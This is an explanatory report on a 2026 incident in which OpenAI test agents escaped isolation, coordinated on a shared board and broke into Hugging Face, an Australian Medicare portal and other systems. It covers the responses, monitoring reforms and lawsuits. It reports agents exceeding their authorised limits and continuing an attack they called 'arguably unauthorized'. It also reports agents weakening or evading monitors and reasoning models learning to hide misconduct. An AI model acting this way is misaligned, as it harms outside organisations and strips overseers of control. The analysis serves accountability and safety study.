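In an example with invented numbers, an average of one agent gets out if the agents cannot communicate. If they all read the same board, they can all use a way out that any one of them finds, and the average rises to about 630. The example shows why closing one weakness, a reasonable response to isolated agents, was a poor response to agents that shared what they found.

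According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also cleared the message board as a side effect. Someone who opened the new service on 6 July to investigate would have found the board empty, although the old messages should have survived in the stored copy.

OpenAI has not explained why the finding of 27 June did not reach the leaders of the response on 5 July. One possibility is that the June investigation ended with "no action required", so nobody had a reason to look it up. Requiring whoever opened the July incident to first search for earlier alerts about the same service would have helped. Such a search needs centralised information, but not more centralised decision-making.

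Weekends may also have played a part. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays, with 5 July falling on the Independence Day weekend. Companies tend to have fewer specialists available on such days, though OpenAI has not said whether this affected its response.

### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, made between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to the company's reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, including the preparation before the agents got in. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 80 more actions while a responder spent half an hour reading an alert.

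The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the timeline skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They took less than 13 hours to get from one server to several of the company's clusters (groups of connected machines). Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said a talented human hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks. A company that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed the agents' entire advance.

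Hugging Face detected the attack when a language model that sorts through its security data connected several signals. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. They also reported the attack to law enforcement. Analysis agents then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

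Hugging Face first tried to do that analysis with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. This slowed the investigation. Staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for the agents in its test.

Hugging Face therefore recognised the attack before OpenAI did. Detection was easier for Hugging Face in one respect, because nobody has a legitimate reason to take control of its servers, whereas OpenAI's staff were watching for intruders in a place where they had told agents to practise intrusion. Hugging Face was also too slow. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

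### Two companies investigating the same attack

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, apparently using a tool built for security research. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

It was a sensible question for a customer to ask. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards broken, so nothing in the announcement pointed directly to OpenAI. But within the previous two weeks, agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems during a security test, and OpenAI had then resumed such tests. Anyone who had seen the observations from May, June and early July would have had good reason to also ask whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were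 OpenAI's.

Accounts of this contact differ. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until about 20 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control*. The customer enquiry may have gone to someone else at Hugging Face, but neither company has cleared this up.

OpenAI discovered its role largely by accident. After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the shared service. The alert had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, five o'clock on Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets and took control of one of the machines their test environment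 ran on. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, they could have taken about 900 actions in that time.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that made sense only when combined with the other's, and they connected it on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found passwords for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them because of the attack. It also told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its own investigation.

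If they had compared this evidence on 17 July, they might have made the match three days earlier. That would have been too late to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, but it could have given OpenAI two days to stop the agents before they got into its own secrets on 19 July. This would have required OpenAI to approach Hugging Face as a possible source of the attack, not just a possible victim.

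Stopping everything took longer than making the match. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, but on 29 July staff found one more version still running. Nobody was in doubt about the decision by then, but stopping a model depends on knowing everywhere it runs.

### What outside investigators could examine

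METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days in total between late July and mid-August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the researchers, and invited them back twice after they asked how it had selected the transcripts and pointed out gaps. They began with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later received 1,196 chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. They estimate that the transcripts they ended up with cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

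This let the researchers learn a lot about the agents but little about the company. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the behaviour in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the company's handling of the incident, so the researchers did not assess what the internal team did in May, the advice of 27 June or the decision to resume on 7 July. They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and METR and Redwood's at 91, but the longer report adds very little about who at OpenAI knew what.

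OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stood by their conclusions.

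The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught that distortion, but they expect they missed others, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

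### The warnings that executives reportedly set aside

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in the New York Times on 29 September, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no extra security measures followed.

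The Times saw the messages, so its report is stronger evidence than an account from memory. But it does not name the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly, or reproduce the emails. Readers therefore can't tell exactly when the employees wrote, which executives answered or what else was in the exchange. Staff also told the paper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but the article does not say that either man received these emails.

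An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. In the remarks the paper quotes, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees.

If the account is accurate, the failure was in a decision by the company's leaders, who received the warning, had the authority to act on it, and put the release date first, much as Columbia's managers worried about their schedule. Unlike the signals of May and June, the warning concerned a general weakness rather than a particular agent. Executives at a fast-growing company probably receive more requests for staff, time and safeguards than they can grant. But a request for better monitoring deserves more weight than most, because without monitoring they cannot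 find out whether they were right to refuse the others.

OpenAI's later findings support the employees on the substance. The company already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on its own staff's coding work and less on research tests. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is probably somewhat generous, because the company set up the monitoring after it knew what to look for. But even less capable monitoring would have had a chance of detecting an agent that described its own misconduct in plain English.

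### "With the benefit of hindsight"

OpenAI wrote in August that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but did not say which signals it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes the same sentence. The Straits Times changed "could have" to "should have" when it paraphrased the statement in September, which turned a remark about what was possible into an admission of fault.

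The phrase is fair as a description of the outcome. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation, and the staff who saw a few notes in May could hardly have predicted that 700 agents would break into another company. Their colleagues would probably also have thought it very unlikely.

But staff could see that something was wrong without predicting the attack. In May the team saw internet access that OpenAI's own rules did not allow, and in June responders knew that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. Both broke limits that the company had set in advance, and staff recognised at least part of what they were seeing at the time. As with Columbia, that was reason enough to look further.

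Whether responders also had good reason to stop the test depends on how often they got alerts like the one on 27 June, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The pause after 5 July lasted about two days. If they got one such alert a month, pausing for two days each time would have delayed testing only slightly. If they got ten, the pauses would have taken up to 20 days a month, and they would have needed a stricter rule. For example, they could have stopped only when an investigation confirmed that agents had got past their isolation, a condition the June alert would still have met.

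The restart on 7 July is the easiest decision to question without hindsight. By then the leaders of the response themselves knew that the service had been taken over, and the evaluations had already stopped, so waiting another week would only have delayed the result. They had reason to think the danger was over, because they had fixed the weakness they knew about. But before restarting, they could have asked the responders from June and the teams running the models, who each had part of the answer, whether they had seen anything similar.

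## How OpenAI rebuilt its alert and decision chain, and how it did in September 2026

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have made it much harder to let the test of 27 June continue. It was part of a wider change in how the company responds to incidents, and an agent's escape onto the internet in September tested some of these changes.

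### What OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI wrote in a blog post on 26 August that weaknesses in how it handled and escalated early warnings had contributed to the attack, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In a technical report published the same day, it used the milder "could have". The "should have" that The Straits Times printed in September was therefore probably OpenAI's own wording.

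In the technical report, OpenAI promises a single process for safety, security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) incidents. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Severity levels will determine what staff must escalate and how they must respond. Example triggers include agents trying to get past the barriers around them and coordinating without permission, both of which responders saw in June. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as what monitors detect, name the teams that must take part, and state who makes which decisions. Most of this was still a plan in August, but the new alerts and the 30-minute rule were already in use.

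| Step | June and July 2026 | Announced in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | No monitoring of agents' reasoning in the hacking tests | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Report | Unusual agent behaviour did not fit the safety or security categories | One process, a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, and round-the-clock paging for the worst alerts |
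| Decision | A test ran on unless someone saw a reason to stop it | Staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false |
| Containment | On 19 July staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests | Tools, still in development, for halting every test of a given kind |
| Restart | Hacking tests resumed two days after responders opened an incident | Stated decision rights for approving a restart (planned) |

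OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. On 7 August the company had decided that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI says it is "centralizing" its incident response, a term that fits its handling of information better than its decision-making. Observations from monitors and employees go into one process, and the most serious alerts reach the safety, security and research teams together. That should make it harder for one group to find a message board without the others hearing of it. The authority to stop experiments moves down to the responders who receive these alerts, who can end the experiments concerned. Restarting them will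 require approval.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

The rule reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers couldn't meet. People at OpenAI who want an activity to continue must now determine "conclusively", in the company's wording, that the alert is wrong, so a responder who thinks an alert is probably false but can't prove it should still pause. The rule also makes pausing less awkward, because a responder who halts an expensive training run after half an hour is following instructions and doesn't have to defend a personal judgement to the researchers.

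If the rule had applied on 19 July, staff should have paused the tests by about 12:33 UTC, five hours before they began to stop them. It should also have led to a pause on 27 June, because the agents really were exchanging messages and moving around the network.

But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and someone has to decide which those are. The June responders might have given their alert a lower severity, or called it a false positive because a hacking test is expected to produce hacking. The department head in the invented company did much the same by using the word "minor". Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed in October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI did not rate either incident at the highest severity, the only level that pages its security team immediately.

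Half an hour is also a long time for an agent. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up a concern, and they then have another 30 minutes to decide. The monitor may take a while to look in the first place. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the company is moving towards checks at least every half hour on its most advanced training and its internal coding agents. If each step takes as long as its target allows, the time from misconduct to pause is

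30 + 30 + 30 = 90 minutes.

At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take about 245 actions in that time. The number should usually be lower, because OpenAI reported in October that its most urgent alerts generally reach staff within 15 minutes. The company eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI tested its expanded monitors, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (published 29 October 2026), by running the recorded activity from July through them. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the actual July incident, the alert that led to the response came six days after that intrusion ended.

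This result is encouraging, but it needs the same caution as OpenAI's earlier claim of more than a day's warning. OpenAI wrote in August that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack, so success on the July recordings is weaker evidence that the monitor would handle something new. No one outside the company has published a check of the replay.

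It is also unclear when the half hour begins. According to the technical report, agents got back onto the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, more than 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after they got back online would have come about three days before the breach, much earlier than "more than 30 hours" suggests. The numbers fit better if the half hour began with an escape on 9 July, when agents took control of the machine running their test environment.

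The difference matters because OpenAI also believes, according to the Tribune, that the warning would have let responders interrupt the activity "well before our models were able to access external services". By the morning of 9 July, agents were already running commands in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. An alert late that day could still have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been too late for Modal's customer.

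A replay also cannot show how responders would have interpreted an alert, only when it would have arrived. The alert of 27 June arrived in time too, but it did not lead to a stop.

### The escape in September

In September, during a training run, an agent found a gap in the barriers around its environment, reached the live internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a human responder began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

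*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the escape to 20 September, a Sunday. A response within minutes on a weekend is a good sign, given that the alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came on weekends. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly.

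The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, and training resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore seems to have begun on 20 September, the day of the escape. The company had also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. The two pauses add up to 25 days without that training on its latest models within a few months.

The length and breadth of the pause are probably the best evidence that OpenAI's decisions had changed. On 7 July the company resumed hacking tests as soon as it had repaired the one weakness it knew about. In September it treated a single escape as a sign that other environments might have similar gaps, and stopped work in all of them while it strengthened the barriers. A responder has the authority to end one run, but halting the company's most advanced training was presumably a decision for its leaders. That was appropriate, because the halt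 affected teams that had nothing to do with the escape.

One successful detection is weak evidence of how reliable the monitors are. A system that caught only one escape in four would still have had a 25 per cent chance of catching this one. OpenAI also knows about the September escape because its monitors detected it, and any they missed might not be recorded. The published times end when the responder began the review, so they don't show how long the agent stayed connected or how close the decision came to the 30-minute limit.

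### False alarms and missed cases

The value of the 30-minute rule depends heavily on how often the alerts are wrong, because every false alert that staff can't disprove in time causes a needless pause. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October post gives no detection rates.

False alarms seem to be common, since OpenAI says they prevent it from paging staff around the clock for everything it monitors. Only alerts from its most advanced training can page someone at any hour. Elsewhere, the company limits pages to working hours or has turned them off. This is narrower than the August announcement, which promised a page at any hour for the most severe alerts. The September escape happened in the training with the best coverage, but the July attack came out of tests. If tests are subject to these limits, an alert from one at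 5 a.m. on a Sunday might wait until Monday.

To reduce false alarms, OpenAI passes suspicious activity through up to four layers of automated review before alerting a person. Simple detectors, set to catch as much as possible, look for worrying patterns inside the model. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If that model also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records.

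These layers can also discard real alerts, as can a chain of people who must all approve a stop. If three layers in a row each pass on 95 per cent of real cases, and their mistakes are independent, only 86 per cent of real cases (0.95^3) reach staff. OpenAI partly remedies this in the first layer by sending on a random 5 per cent of the activity that the detectors marked as harmless. Downs recommended something similar for officials who wanted to check what their subordinates told them. OpenAI's most advanced training skips the first layer and goes straight to the second.

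The monitors also depend partly on agents writing out their reasoning openly, as they did during the July attack. If training penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning rather than stop misbehaving. OpenAI has seen this happen in earlier research, so it doesn't change a model's reward when a training example sets off the monitors. OpenAI also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. Monitors that worked well on the July agents may therefore work less well on later models.

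METR and Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring in a three-week exercise that ended on 11 August. They tested the version in use until 21 July, so their findings describe the old system better than the new one. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, they found that about 10 per cent of the coding activity that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. They also found that an agent could postpone its review and that monitoring could miss some newly started agents.

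These gaps are serious because a company that believes it is watching everything has no reason to look for what it is missing. However, the exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR's original notice said OpenAI had fixed all of them, but METR corrected it a week later.

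### What has changed since October

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes training its models without live internet access and monitoring all internal use of tools. Removing internet access makes a fast alert less critical, although the September agent was also in an environment that was supposed to have no connection. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, that its monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to have software end any work that does not meet this requirement. This would apply the reversed burden of proof before an activity starts.

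Monitoring also informs slower decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) explains that signs of misalignment during training help the company decide whether to continue or change a run.

At the end of October, the 30-minute rule still relied on people. OpenAI was working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody had dismissed a critical alert within half an hour. If OpenAI connected this safeguard to Control Room, which cuts off a model on instruction, it would contain an incident even if the person on call slept through the page. However, every false alarm that nobody answered would also stop a run.

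## Incidents that affected parties and the public learned of late, 2026

OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets out when its staff should pause an activity. It does not help an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered and that may not know anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it 84 days later. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents involving their models between July and September.

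Four dates show where the time went in each case. A blank cell means that no source gives the date.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | | | About 19 September |
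| Meta's model | | | | 5 August |

Only the Medicare case has all four dates. The public learned of it after about

55 + 29 + 14 = 98 days.

OpenAI took 55 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government, which announced it 14 days later.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. It found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI told Services Australia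 that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information.

This happened before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States. The best account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nobody picked up the message until 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours later.

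On Monday the agency's security staff began checking whether the weakness was real, and repairs were under way the same day. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. That day they reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

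The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute more slowly, nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia's security teams, but the agency first asked it for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting. The post adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

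Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on Thursday 24 September, Australian time (date from Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). He complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable.

Both complaints seem fair. A public inbox suits an outsider who finds a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting something its own agent had done. The email stated that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to get in, but it described a "security vulnerability", which made it easy to treat like any other tip. OpenAI could also have told the Signals Directorate directly.

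The government's own nine-day delay did less harm, because security staff could start repairs without the prime minister's office. But by early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had reached non-public data on at least five federal and state government websites. The National Cyber Security Coordinator was better placed than Services Australia to judge whether other agencies needed a warning, but also had to wait nine days.

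### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a faster report from Britain

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months after it happened. Anthropic said the breaches happened because it had misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

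The package incident is a good argument for public disclosure. A developer can write privately to three organisations it knows its models entered, but it may not be able to identify everyone who has downloaded a package from a public library. A public warning may be the only way to reach those people.

Google confirmed around 19 September that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP story, reports that Gemini guessed login credentials. Guessing often leaves a record of failed login attempts, so the three companies may have had a better chance than Services Australia of noticing the intrusion themselves. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, but that date alone doesn't show whether it disclosed quickly or slowly.

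The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on runs of 25 to 28 July within about a week, which shows that a public report can come quickly when someone examines the runs soon after they finish. Comparing OpenAI with the Institute is a little unfair, because OpenAI had to search billions of old runs for incidents it did not know about, while the Institute was reporting on four days of runs. But the comparison is fair for the 29 days after OpenAI found the Medicare breach, when it also knew which run to examine.

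### Why the news took so long

More than half of the Medicare delay occurred because nobody had reviewed OpenAI's logs of what the agent did. The agent was doing research rather than practising hacking, so staff had no particular reason to look for an intrusion. The company recognised the intrusion only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look back.

By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search, using about 7,000 specialised processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The search goes back to November 2025. Looking for every contact with an outside website would not narrow the results much, because some agents, such as one researching medical spending, are supposed to visit websites. By early October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations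 around the world about incidents involving its agents.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators, including METR, told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A monitor can raise an alert, but if a prompt is the only restraint, a model that ignores it may leave only a log entry.

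An outside evaluator can add another handover of information. Suppose one firm tests models for three developers and leaves the same gap in each test environment. Models from all three could get out through it, and the evaluator might hold the logs while each developer knows only about its own model. When one developer finds an intrusion, the other two need to know immediately, but the evaluator's contracts may require it to keep each client's results confidential. The evaluator and the developer may also each assume the other will tell the victim, much as FAA officials on 11 September thought warning pilots was the airlines' job. Their contract can prevent this by specifying who must tell the victim.

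The duty to notify a victim was also unclear. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, though its government was considering one. OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome such a regime. OpenAI has promised a task force with independent Australian experts to improve notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

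Legal review can also delay a notice, because a company's early and incomplete admission may later be used as evidence against it. It is unclear how much this contributed to OpenAI's 29-day delay. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave a different reason at the inquiry's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected.

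### The argument for waiting

Kwon's reason is respectable. A first reading of a log can be wrong, and a company that sends alarming messages and then withdraws them wastes people's time and makes them less likely to heed the next one. There is also a case for keeping an unfixed weakness secret, since announcing it shows other attackers where to look.

The argument for secrecy applies only to telling the public. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and a private message to the agency would not have revealed the weakness to the public. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, so since at least June, anyone who found it could have used it. Repairs began within one working day of staff reading the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, repairs would have started about four weeks earlier.

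It is hard to say how much danger those weeks added, but a small daily risk builds up. Suppose there was a 0.5 per cent chance each day that someone else would find the weakness and use it. Over 29 days the chance would be

1 − 0.995^29 = 0.14.

The figure of 0.5 per cent is invented, but Services Australia's response gives an estimate of the work an early warning causes. The agency took about two working days to confirm that the weakness was real. If only half of such warnings were right, it would spend about four working days for each real weakness it found. Most organisations would accept that much work to learn that a stranger can run commands on their server.

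The argument about uncertain facts is stronger, but the Medicare dates count against it too. A useful first notice needed little more than the server's address, the time and what the agent had done. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company took another four weeks to send a five-paragraph notice. Services Australia was also better placed to answer some of the remaining questions, such as what the server held and whether anyone else had used the same route, so telling the agency early would have been a way to check the facts.

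Early notice matters most when the victim cannot detect the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, but Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia depended on OpenAI to report the breach, and OpenAI waited to learn more before sending that email.

OpenAI has since changed its position. It apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the hearing "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. This is sensible because the company can say in its first message that the investigation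 has just begun, and correct that message in later ones.

Waiting to tell the public is easier to defend. Albanese's announcement came ten days after repairs started, and an announcement on 10 September would have exposed a portal that anyone could still break into. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. Some of that concern may have been about embarrassment, but a government needs time to find out whether patients' data are safe before millions of patients ask.

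Once the weakness is fixed, further silence mostly protects reputations, and it removes a reason for other organisations to search their own logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and other developers may find old incidents the same way when they read about a new one. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

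### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. No court has ruled on the claims.

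The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's own account of the June alert supports something between failing to notice a sign and deciding to ignore it, because staff saw the message board and judged that the test could continue. The complaint also states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to the company's technical report, an alert about its own systems came first.

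According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's allegation that the company had made 27 incidents public. On those figures, OpenAI had not told the public about at least 53.

OpenAI did not necessarily hide 53 break-ins. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 cases were reported by the company itself and are not separately confirmed attacks. Some may have affected only OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI may have privately told the victims of others, since it had contacted more than 100 organisations by early October. Without a list, outsiders can't tell how many of the undisclosed incidents harmed anyone or whether those affected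 know.

Bonta's office says it tried to get such a list and failed. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the claim that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. When OpenAI received a subpoena in October, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would provide information about the incident and the steps it had taken.

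The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes Pusateri's response to the lawsuit. He said the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The Anthropic and Google incidents give his first point some support, but they don't address the complaint about the subpoenas, which concerns what OpenAI told investigators afterwards.

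OpenAI's monitors flagged the September escape within minutes, but the lawsuit reportedly also alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If this is true, OpenAI's published timeline left out the slowest part of the response, and staff may have exceeded the company's 30-minute limit for serious alerts.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalty would be

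80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than OpenAI was spending each day on reviewing its logs. A court could count violations quite differently. The state also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it also gives other companies a reason to disclose less. Bonta's case against OpenAI used the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer's lawyers might conclude that publishing such a finding is unwise. The most open company will look the worst if publishing brings legal trouble and silence does not.

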